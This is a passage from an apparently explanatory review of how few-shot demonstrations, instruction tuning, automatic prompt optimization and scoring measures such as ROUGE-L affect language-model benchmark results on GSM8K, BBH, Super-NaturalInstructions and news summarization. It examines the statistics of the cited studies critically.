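Cheng and colleagues take these results as further support for zero-shot prompts. But LogiQA has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%, twice the few-shot score of the 72B model. The 7B model's 3.72% on the LSAT is also far below guessing. Scores this low suggest that many outputs contained no answer that the program could read, and Cheng and colleagues mention repetitive and illogical text. The demonstrations clearly disrupted the models' output, but we can't tell from these scores whether they made the models worse at logic or reading.

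### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning seems to make models better at learning new labels from demonstrations but worse at overriding the usual meaning of familiar ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM, a base model, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. In one test they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the model had to learn from the demonstrations what each word stood for. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6%. When the demonstrations used reversed labels, PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM never did worse than guessing.

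This doesn't hold for every instruction-tuned model. One such model, text-davinci-002, followed reversed labels on most questions. Its training differed from Flan-PaLM's, and Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two models.

Training on few-shot prompts can make a model rely less on the labels in its examples. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a model with extra training on many tasks in few-shot form, and found that random labels lowered its scores by less than 1 point. They suggest that this training taught the model to use the easiest parts of a demonstration, such as its layout, and ignore the rest.

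*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a similar division in newer models. Instruction tuning generally raised scores on benchmarks of ability, and the tuned models could still use demonstrations on them. But it lowered accuracy on tasks where the model must adapt its answers closely to the demonstrations. The paper suggests three possible causes: tendencies too strong for a few demonstrations to override, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

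The first cause has some indirect support. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models toward one side of six pairs of opposing perspectives. At the start, the models were easy to steer toward either side with a prompt, but as training continued, it became harder to steer them toward the opposite side. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the models gave the answer they had learned in training, whichever side the prompt specified.

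İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, looked at the effect on few-shot scores. They mixed the weights of a base model, W_B, with those of its instruction-tuned version, W_I:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) × W_B + λ × W_I.

λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the instruction-tuned model. The experiment covered nine values of λ for each of 18 models on 21 few-shot tasks, with new demonstrations drawn at random for every test question. The table gives the average scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

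| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Best mixture | λ of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 |
| Llama 3 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 |

For all 18 models, the best score came at a value of λ below 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight of the nine values tested are below 1. If the best value were a matter of chance, all 18 models would still peak below 1 about 12% of the time ((8/9)¹⁸ ≈ 0.12). The size of the gains is more convincing, at least for older models. The best mixture beat the instruction-tuned model by 5.0 points for Llama 2 70B and 5.3 for the first Mistral 7B.

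The base version scored higher than the instruction-tuned one for nine of the 18 models and lower for the other nine. In the Llama family, the base version scored higher up to Llama 3, and the instruction-tuned version scored higher from Llama 3.1 on. Developers may have become better at preserving few-shot performance during instruction tuning.

The study has no zero-shot scores for comparison, so it doesn't show that tuned models learn less from demonstrations. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that tuning may make models lose some knowledge, or may make their answers longer and more conversational, which makes them harder for a program to read. The second cause would again be about format.

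### Tasks with unfamiliar rules

Demonstrations can teach the most when the model doesn't already know the rule. In base-9 addition, for example, 5 + 6 = 12, because eleven is one nine and two ones. A model that learned only the answer format from this demonstration would still add in base 10 and answer 7 + 8 with 15, which has the right format but is wrong because the base-9 answer is 16. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that instruction-tuned models struggle with such tasks, and takes this as a sign that they rely on patterns from pretraining.

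Models can still learn some new rules from a prompt. In Fioravanti and colleagues' tests, where addition came before multiplication, ten random demonstrations raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 27 points. Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain a gain that large, since the model only had to give a number, but the study didn't separate the effect of learning the format from that of learning the rule.

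Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, designed a test to separate learning the task from learning the answer format. They replaced many of the words in a dataset with unrelated words. In one version, each replaced word always became the same word, so "school" always became "apple", for example. In the other, each occurrence of "school" became a different random word. Both versions had the same format, labels and set of replaced words, but only the consistent one had a rule to learn, so any difference in score should come from learning that rule.

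These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on product reviews with 60% of the vocabulary replaced:

| Demonstrations | Random replacement | Consistent replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 61.8% | 67.6% | 5.8 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

The difference was still growing at 50 demonstrations, while the scores in the 2022 study of random labels levelled off at eight demonstrations. That makes sense if a few demonstrations are enough to teach a format but a new vocabulary takes many. On two other datasets, the difference stayed below 4 points and did not keep growing.

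Fang and colleagues tested four base models on four datasets, with 20 demonstrations. Consistent replacement gave the higher score in 13 of the 16 cases, by up to 9.5 points. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the base version on both kinds of text, but the gap between the two kinds was similar in both versions, so instruction tuning had not removed this ability. The conditions were favorable, however, because Fang and colleagues chose demonstrations containing the words that were replaced in the test question where possible. A fixed demonstration set, like the eight for GSM8K, can't be matched to each question.

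A whole language is much harder to learn from a prompt than a list of replaced words. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) invented ten languages by swapping the letters of real ones, such as German, Turkish and Hindi, and asked GPT-5.1 to translate them. Given only the text, the model produced unrelated sentences. Translations into English improved as the researchers added word meanings, three example translations of similar sentences, and notes on grammar. The examples helped with particular words and kept the translation on topic, so they gave the model more than the answer format. Even with all the materials, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations into the invented languages got better than the worst possible score from an automatic judge.

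## Are the expert-written examples for GSM8K and BBH the best ones?

The expert-written examples are probably not the best ones, at least for BBH. Their hand-written solutions greatly raised the scores of 2023 models, but automatic searches have since found prompts that work better on many BBH tasks. On GSM8K, most alternatives have gained less.

### What the written reasoning adds

Zheng and colleagues tested five models with answer-only and chain-of-thought demonstrations, keeping the shot count the same. All scores are percentages.

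| Benchmark | Demonstrations | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8-shot | answer-only | 18.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| GSM8K, 8-shot | chain-of-thought | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 | 92.1 |
| BBH, 3-shot | answer-only | 52.8 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 70.8 |
| BBH, 3-shot | chain-of-thought | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
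| MMLU, 5-shot | answer-only | 68.3 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| MMLU, 5-shot | chain-of-thought | 62.8 | 54.8 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 82.2 |

Including reasoning in the demonstrations at least doubled every model's GSM8K score and added 12 to 19 points on BBH, but it lowered the MMLU scores of four of the five models. Using more answer-only demonstrations did not match the gain from reasoning on GSM8K, where going from five to eight changed each score by at most 0.9 points.

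Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by what the benchmarks test: MMLU mostly requires knowledge, while GSM8K and BBH require reasoning. A model can recall which river flows through Cairo without working anything out. In the baker problem, it must calculate 4 × 6 before subtracting 9, but an answer-only demonstration leads it to give the final number immediately. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* that language models perform a fixed number of sequential operations for each token, so a long calculation may need more operations than one token allows. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there.

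MMLU includes some calculation, and *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that reasoning left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 lost 8.7 points. A longer answer gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake or depart from the required format, but the scores don't show which happened.

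Most of GPT-4's gain on GSM8K didn't depend on the hand-written solutions. When Zheng and colleagues asked its June 2023 version to reason without examples, it scored 38 points above the answer-only score in the table. The hand-written solutions added only 8 more points.

The choice of reasoning steps can still matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o simple tasks such as a parity check, which asks whether a count is odd or even. The model got 58% right without written reasoning, 94% when it chose its own steps, 100% when the prompt prescribed well-chosen steps, and 42% when the prescribed steps were correct but poorly suited to the task. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so 42% is no different from guessing, but the drop from 94% is too large to be chance. A correct human-written solution can therefore still be a poor guide for a model.

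### Rewriting the BBH prompts

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether rewording could improve the standard BBH prompts. They started from the human-written text for eight tasks and tuned it for text-bison, one of Google's PaLM 2 models. Half of each task's questions served for the search and the other half for the final test. The search worked as follows:

1. Split the prompt into sentences. Depending on the task, 17 to 37 of them could change, including the questions and reasoning in the demonstrations.
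2. Pick one of the four best prompts found so far, and pick a sentence in it.
3. Have a second PaLM 2 model reword that sentence while keeping its meaning.
4. Score the new prompt on the training questions, and keep it if it is among the best four.
5. Repeat until the search has scored 50 prompts.

Keeping four prompts lets the search recover from a bad change that happened to score well. Hsieh and colleagues also used the results of earlier steps in two ways. The rewording model saw up to four earlier rewrites of similar sentences, each arranged so that the better version came second. And in about half of the steps, the program picked the sentence with the highest value of

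x·w + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

instead of picking at random. Here x is a list of numbers that represents the sentence, and w is a set of weights fitted to the score changes so far. The first term predicts how much a rewrite will help. The matrix A records which kinds of sentence the search has already tried, so the second term is larger for unfamiliar ones. The constant α, set to 0.05, controls how much that counts.

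The table gives accuracy in percent, with the rewritten prompts averaged over three searches.

| Task | Original prompt | Rewritten, training half | Rewritten, test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 58.9 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| Translation errors | 54.4 | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 58.0 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| Formal fallacies | 60.0 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| Adjective order | 74.4 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
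| Unclosed brackets | 16.0 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| Coloured objects | 82.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 38.8 | 59.8 | 54.7 |
| Average | 55.3 | 65.6 | 63.5 |

Hsieh and colleagues' main result is an average gain of 9.2 points, but that figure includes the questions they used for the search. The 8.2-point gain on the test half is a fairer measure.

The gains on single tasks are less certain. The original scores appear to cover all the questions, while the test scores cover half of them. With 250 questions and accuracy near 60%, the accuracy on a randomly chosen half differs from the accuracy on the full set by a standard deviation of about 3 points. The gains of 4 to 5 points on three tasks could therefore partly reflect an easier test half. For the average over eight tasks, this error is only about 1 point, so it can't explain the average gain.

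Many of the successful changes look trivial. In the logical deduction prompt, "Eli finished last" became "Eli came in last place", and "Let's think step by step" became "Let's think things through one step at a time". These and a few similar edits raised accuracy on all questions from 38.8% to 56%. When Hsieh and colleagues tuned only the "step by step" sentences, the average test score over the eight tasks rose 3.4 points, so most of the full gain came from changes elsewhere in the prompts.

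Such edits probably helped because the new wording happened to suit text-bison, not because it explained the tasks better. One edit made the reasoning wrong. The formal fallacies prompt said that anyone who is not Clyde's great-grandfather is Brian's stepbrother, and the rewording model changed this to say that anyone who is Brian's stepbrother is not Clyde's great-grandfather. According to Hsieh and colleagues, this edit raised the training score and lowered the test score. Their figures for the finished prompt can't all be right, though, because they give 76% on all questions but 92.1% and 83.1% on the two halves.

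### Solutions written by the model itself

A search can also replace the demonstrations entirely. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) found that on BBH with PaLM 2 models, choosing the demonstrations generally mattered more than tuning the instruction.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took this further in *From Few to Many*, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 BBH tasks it had not yet mastered. They had the model solve 75 training questions per task and kept the solutions with correct answers. A search then tested 32 subsets of these solutions as demonstrations, favoring subsets that were small and scored well. The model solved the training questions again with the best subset in the prompt, producing a new pool of solutions for the next round.

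| Demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75 model-written solutions, right or wrong | 74.1% |
| All solutions with correct answers | 79.6% |
| Best subset, first round | 82.1% |
| New solutions written with that subset | 84.6% |
| Best subset, second round | 85.8% |
| New solutions written with that subset | 87.1% |

Rewriting the solutions twice without selecting a subset gave only 82.4%, so the selection mattered. Much of the first round's gain came from one task, tracking seven shuffled objects, where the score rose from 62.3% to 95.8%. Without that task, the average after the first selection would have been only about 0.4 points above the score for all correct solutions. The later rounds raised scores on a wider range of tasks.

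These results show that a model's first correct solutions are far from the best demonstrations for it. The main comparison leaves out the three human-written demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how much better the final ones are.

### One example at a time on GSM8K

Some of the eight standard GSM8K solutions may suit a given test question better than others. To test this, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, prompted code-davinci-002 with each solution alone and recorded which test questions the model solved.

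One demonstration picked at random gave about 52% accuracy, compared with about 60% for all eight. Chen and colleagues call a demonstration *positive* for a question if the model answers correctly with it alone, and *negative* otherwise. At least six of the eight demonstrations were positive on 40.0% of the questions, and at most one was positive on 28.3%.

About 83% of the questions had at least one positive demonstration. Chen and colleagues conclude that one positive demonstration greatly outperforms all eight, and that models are bad at finding the useful example in a longer prompt. But they could identify the positive ones only by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, which an evaluator can't do for a real test.

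The 83% would be high even if no demonstration suited any question better than another. For example, if each new prompt gives the model an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get the question right at least once in eight prompts with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%. The 83% therefore reflects both real differences between examples and the benefit of eight attempts. A fairer comparison would use training questions to pick one demonstration and keep it for the whole test.

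The same problem affects the most surprising result. For questions with at least six positive demonstrations, Chen and colleagues started with one of these in the prompt, and accuracy was about 99%. Adding a second positive demonstration lowered accuracy significantly, and with six it was still below the starting point. For the hard questions, they started with one negative demonstration, and adding more raised accuracy. They attribute both results to interference between the examples.

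Selection alone would produce the same pattern. If the model gets certain questions right with 80% of all prompts, and the first prompt is already known to work on them, accuracy starts near 100% and a different prompt brings it back towards 80%. Accuracy on questions chosen because the model failed them starts near zero and can only rise. Cheng and colleagues' error counts showed how easily a new prompt changes individual answers. Interference may still occur, but Chen and colleagues would have needed a control to demonstrate it, such as a harmless rewording of the first positive example.

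### Optimized prompts on newer models

Automatically selecting examples has had little effect on GSM8K scores in recent tests. *P3* (2025) compared several methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with four demonstrations for each method that used them. The model scored 81.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations and 81.1% with demonstrations selected by DSPy, a widely used program for optimizing prompts. It scored 84.8% with the paper's own method.

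*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) used DSPy on six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B. One method collected solutions that had scored well on training problems, tried 16 random combinations of up to three as examples, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation problems. On GSM8K, the six models averaged 87.9% when the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples, and 88.8% with the selected examples. Qwen3 4B gained 3.2 points, and no other model gained more than 1.1. Over all seven benchmarks, the average rose from 66.2% to at most 66.3%, although the selected examples added over 1,700 tokens to each prompt.

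This is good evidence that DSPy's usual settings find little to improve, but weaker evidence that no better examples exist. The GSM8K validation set had only 100 problems, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the search could easily miss a set of examples that was truly 1 or 2 points better. Aali and colleagues also limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored above 84.0%, well below GPT-4's result from 2023. The study also did not test the standard eight demonstrations.

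Small models have gained more from a different kind of prompt. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write a general step-by-step guide for each task, then refined the guide for each small model and added one example. On BBH, these prompts beat three chain-of-thought demonstrations by 3.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 2.9 for Mistral-7B and 5.2 for Phi-3-mini. On GSM8K, they beat the better of the one-shot and three-shot prompts by 0.3, 8.0 and 3.3 points respectively. The GSM8K gains were measured on at most a few hundred problems, so only Mistral-7B's is clearly more than chance.

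### A common condition or a ceiling

A score with a standard demonstration set tells us how a model does under a common condition. It doesn't tell us the model's ceiling, the highest score it could reach with any demonstrations. Let f₀ be the setup with the standard set, C(M) the ceiling of model M, and

h(M) = C(M) − S(M, f₀)

the part of the ceiling that the standard set leaves unused. For two models A and B,

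S(A, f₀) − S(B, f₀) = [C(A) − C(B)] − [h(A) − h(B)].

The difference between their standard scores equals the difference between their ceilings only if the standard set leaves the same amount unused in both.

Nobody can try every possible set of examples, so the best achievable score is unknown. A search can only give a lower bound on it, which the evaluator has to measure on questions the search did not use. For text-bison, Hsieh and colleagues showed that the best achievable score was at least about 8 points above the score with the expert-written examples on their eight BBH tasks. This gap must be smaller for the strongest current base models, which already score about 87% on BBH and 93% on GSM8K with few-shot prompts.

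Using the same prompt for every model doesn't fairly compare the best scores they can reach if someone tuned that prompt on one of them. The rewritten BBH prompts went through 50 rounds of improvement on text-bison, so a rival model might gain less from them, or score lower than with the original prompts. Han and colleagues found that even the best position for the examples depends on the model. On BBH's sports task, GPT-4o-mini did better with the examples before the task description, while Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini did better with them after it.

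On other tasks, prompts tuned for one model sometimes help other models and sometimes harm them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned instructions for one model at a time on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The instructions lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when used on a different model. Prompts tuned on chess puzzles transferred better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), helping in 31 of 49 pairings of models and hurting in 16. One prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

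An advantage of the standard GSM8K examples is that Wei and colleagues did not tune the wording on any of the models, though the style may suit some better than others.

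## What do examples change when the answer is free text?

Examples can raise the score of a free-text answer without making the answer better, because the scoring program compares its wording with a reference answer and the model imitates the examples' length and phrasing. Human ratings are scarce, but the clearest ones, from news summaries, suggest that examples greatly improve the summaries base models write but can make those from instruction-tuned models less accurate.

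### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

ROUGE-L, the measure used for Super-NaturalInstructions, finds the longest common subsequence of the answer and the reference. This is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If the answer has m words, the reference n words and the common series L words, then precision is P = L ÷ m, recall is R = L ÷ n, and

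ROUGE-L = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2L ÷ (m + n).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually report it multiplied by 100. Suppose a passage says that a red fox took some eggs, the question is which animal took them, and the reference answer is "the red fox".

| Answer | m | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the red fox | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The animal that took the eggs was the red fox | 10 | 3 | 0.46 |
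| the red deer (wrong) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The full sentence is correct but scores below the wrong answer. A model that sees two demonstrations with three-word answers will probably answer in three words too. Its score on this question then rises from 0.46 to 1.00, although it understood the passage equally well both times.

Fixed labels can cause the same problem. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, cite a task in the benchmark with the labels "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any two labels share two of their three words, so a wrong label scores 0.67. A model that learned only the labels and guessed among them would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.67) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.78.

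A trivial method can therefore score well above zero on the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that copying the output of a random demonstration scores 28.5 on the English test tasks and 50.3 on the tasks in other languages, where GPT-3 scores 51.3. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports that picking a random label in classification tasks and repeating the input in all others scores 38.6 in English. The instruction-tuned model T0 scored lower, at 32.3.

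### What each part of the prompt adds

Wang and colleagues trained a separate version of Tk-Instruct, with 3 billion weights, for each kind of prompt and tested it on new tasks with the same kind of prompt. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| Positive examples | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 (dataset name and task category only) | 45.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 54.3 |
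| 4 | 49.8 | 53.5 |

One example improved the score nearly as much as a definition did, and using both improved it more than either alone. Going from two examples to four changed little. Yin and colleagues trained a model of this size three times with the usual prompt and got a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the drop from 54.3 to 53.5 is near the limit of what chance variation in training could produce.

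Wang and colleagues write that negative examples help a little, but the score in their table is 54.3 with or without two of them. Adding explanations of the examples lowered the score to 52.6, a drop too large to attribute to chance in training.

Each score in the table comes from a different model, so the differences combine the effects of training and testing. Comparing one model's scores across prompts better shows the effect of examples at test time. The version trained on a definition and two examples scored 42.1 with the definition alone, 52.4 with one example added, 54.3 with two and 54.8 with four. As on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the first example produced most of the gain.

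### When training and test prompts differ

Wang and colleagues also tested every version on the prompts of the others.

| Trained on | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained only on examples scored 22.4 when given only a definition, below the score for copying a demonstration's output. The model trained on both definitions and examples performed adequately with every prompt.

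This makes it hard to say how much demonstrations help on this benchmark. Adding two demonstrations to the definition raised the score by 1.4 points for the first model, 29.9 for the second and 12.2 for the third. The models differed only in the prompts used to train them. All three started from the same original T5 model and were tested on the same questions with the same demonstrations.

The mismatch also appears in a much smaller model. Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023), in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*, trained a T5 model with 220 million weights and tested it on definitions alone. It averaged 33.8 over eight runs trained on definitions and 27.7 over eight runs trained on definitions with one example. The larger model's corresponding scores were 45.0 and 42.2. A zero-shot test can thus understate the ability of a model whose training prompts always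 contained examples.

### Which parts of a definition matter

Experts wrote the definitions for human readers, and models use only part of them. Yin and colleagues sorted the text of the English definitions into kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, descriptions of the output and lists of labels. They removed one kind from every definition, retrained the model and tested it on 76 held-out tasks. All prompts kept their two examples. The table gives ROUGE-L for a T5 model with 3 billion weights.

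| Definition | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Words in random order | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Without label information | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| None | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Basic facts about the task and a list of labels | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |

Without its label information, the definition did not improve scores. Two demonstrations can show at most two labels and don't explain when each one applies, so the definition has to supply any other labels and say when to use each. This is probably why definitions added 15 points in classification but only 5 in generation, where the model writes its own text.

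Removing the label information also lowered scores on generation tasks by almost 6 points, even though those tasks have no labels. Yin and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Retraining may be the reason, because a model trained on definitions that lack their most useful part could learn to rely less on definitions in general.

Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes phrases from a definition as long as the score on 100 questions does not fall. It left 41% of the text, and the score on 100 other questions from each task rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The search used labelled questions from every task, so some of this gain comes from fitting each definition to one model and one task. A simpler method, which needed no search, was to rewrite every definition as a short list of input, action and output, and retrain on the result. This raised the score on the official test tasks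 from 54.1 to 55.6.

### Machine-written instructions

*Auto-Instruct* compared a language model's instructions with a weak version of the experts' work, so the model's better results may not mean that it writes better instructions than the experts did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote about 20 instructions for each of 91 tasks, and a smaller model then chose one for each test question. The table gives ROUGE-L scores with text-davinci-003 answering the questions.

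| Instruction | Zero-shot | 3-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.86 | 57.03 |
| Human-written | 46.81 | 60.94 |
| Average candidate | 45.80 | 61.61 |
| Candidate chosen for each question | 49.50 | 64.35 |

The chosen instructions beat the human-written ones by 3.4 points in the 3-shot test. They did better in seven of eight task categories, with gains of 10% in commonsense classification, 9% in word analogies and 8% in dialogue generation. The exception was answerability classification, where the model decides whether a given text contains the answer to a question.

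However, the "human-written" instruction was the benchmark's one-line task summary. The full definition scored 62.41 in the 3-shot test, according to an appendix. With that baseline, the advantage of the chosen instructions shrinks to 1.9 points, and the average candidate falls 0.8 points below the experts. The gains by category were also measured against the one-line summary, so they are probably smaller against the full definitions.

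The model that chose the instructions also learned from ROUGE-L scores, which rewarded it for picking instructions whose answers overlapped more with the reference. The paper has no human ratings that could show whether those answers were better or only closer in wording.

Demonstrations had a much larger effect than the choice of instruction. Three demonstrations added 21 points without an instruction and 14 with the human summary. Adding demonstrations to the human summary raised even GPT-4's score from 54.1 to 67.3. Demonstrations supply the labels and the exact task, which a one-line summary may leave out, and they also show how long an answer should be. We can't tell from a ROUGE-L score how much each of these contributed.

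### Better answers or closer wording?

Wang and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L matches human judgment by having crowdworkers compare model answers with the references on ten questions from each of 60 tasks. A model got credit when its answer was at least as good as the reference. Across several models, the human scores and ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.998, so ROUGE-L can evidently rank models of very different ability. But the test did not vary the demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about whether a gain of a few points from a new prompt reflects better answers.

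Automatic measures match human ratings of single answers much less well when the answers are long. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had three people rate the correctness of answers to 300 questions from 20 of the benchmark's tasks. They then counted how often an automatic measure and the human ratings put a pair of answers in the same order or both scored them as equal.

| Measure | Short answers | Long answers |
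|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.68 | 0.50 |

People gave equal ratings to about 56% of the pairs across all the English tasks. A measure that rated every pair equal would score about 0.56, so ROUGE-L's 0.48 on long answers is poor, although the share of equal ratings may be different for long answers alone.

The best evidence from human raters on the effect of demonstrations themselves comes from news summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested models with no demonstrations and with five, on 100 articles from each of two datasets. Three people rated each summary. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that agree with the article, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. Instruct Davinci is an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

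| Dataset | Source of summary | Demonstrations | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3 | 5 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Instruct Davinci | 0 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Instruct Davinci | 5 | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 |
| XSUM | GPT-3 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| XSUM | GPT-3 | 5 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
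| XSUM | Instruct Davinci | 0 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| XSUM | Instruct Davinci | 5 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| XSUM | reference summaries | – | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

On CNN/DailyMail, demonstrations made the base GPT-3 model's summaries much better on every rating. Without them, the model often failed to follow the instruction, and in one case it added an unrelated question after the summary. Instruct Davinci could already summarize without demonstrations, and adding them did not improve its results.

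On XSUM, both models' summaries became more coherent but less faithful. The demonstrations were XSUM's reference summaries, which are the bold opening sentences of BBC articles. Raters found only 37% of such references faithful, and the models apparently picked up this fault along with the style. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, a drop of over four standard errors for 100 articles, though the result comes from a single set of demonstrations.

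ROUGE-L would not have revealed the problem. Across the models on XSUM, its rank correlation was 0.71 with coherence but −0.27 with faithfulness. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, likewise concluded that automatic measures could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. People strongly preferred these summaries, which GPT-3 wrote from a task description alone, to those of models fine-tuned on the datasets.

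Examples also help base models with tasks other than summarization. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a prompt that uses three demonstrations to get base models to follow requests. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended requests, the prompt worked but scored below instruction tuning. Adding more high-quality demonstrations narrowed the gap. A strong model normally grades MT-Bench answers, so imitating a reference's wording can't explain this result.

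A more recent study used ROUGE-L and a model judge on the same outputs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AcademicEval*, asked models to write the title, abstract or introduction of a research paper from the rest of its text. The demonstrations were two other papers from the same field. The judge, Mixtral-8x22B, compared each output with the human original, and the win rate is the percentage of cases in which it preferred the model's version. These are the results for abstracts:

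| Model | ROUGE-L, zero-shot | ROUGE-L, 2-shot | Win rate, zero-shot | Win rate, 2-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Hermes 2 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 61.1 | 41.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.1 | 24.7 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 24.3 | 23.3 | 77.0 | 72.7 |

For Hermes, the overlap with the real abstracts rose slightly while the win rate fell by 20 points. With about 460 test papers, a win rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so Hermes's drop is real, but the other two models' drops could be due to chance. Across the three models and three writing tasks, ROUGE-L changed by at most 1 point. The win rate fell in eight of the nine comparisons, and in six of them the two measures moved in opposite directions.

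Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tried demonstrations from the authors' collaborators, and report that these helped Mixtral write titles. Mixtral's win rate was 62.7% with collaborators' papers and 45.6% with random papers, while Hermes's was 45.4% with collaborators' papers and 62.5% with random ones. The two models' figures look swapped in one of the two conditions, since the kind of demonstration changed every other win rate for these three models by less than 3 points.

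The win rate could have fallen without the abstracts getting worse. Model judges tend to favour long answers, and demonstrations may have made the abstracts shorter, like real ones. The two papers also tripled the prompt, from about 9,000 tokens to 28,000, close to the models' limit of 32,000. Some of the decline may come from the prompt's length alone.

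## Can the setup change which model comes out ahead?

Yes, if the models respond differently to the change. Write the gap between models A and B under setup f as

G(f) = S(A, f) − S(B, f).

Moving both models to setup g changes the gap by

G(g) − G(f) = [S(A, g) − S(A, f)] − [S(B, g) − S(B, f)].

Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points under one setup. If switching to another setup adds 10 points to both scores, A still leads by 3. If it adds 5 points to A's score and 10 to B's, B leads by 2. The order changes only when the trailing model gains on the leader by more than the original gap.

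This protection disappears when someone takes A's score from one paper and B's from another. As the first section showed, the difference between the published scores then includes S(B, f) − S(B, g), the change in B's score from the setup alone. This error remains even if the change in setup affects both models equally. If eight demonstrations add 8 points to every model's score, comparing one model's 8-shot score with another's zero-shot score favors the first model by 8 points.

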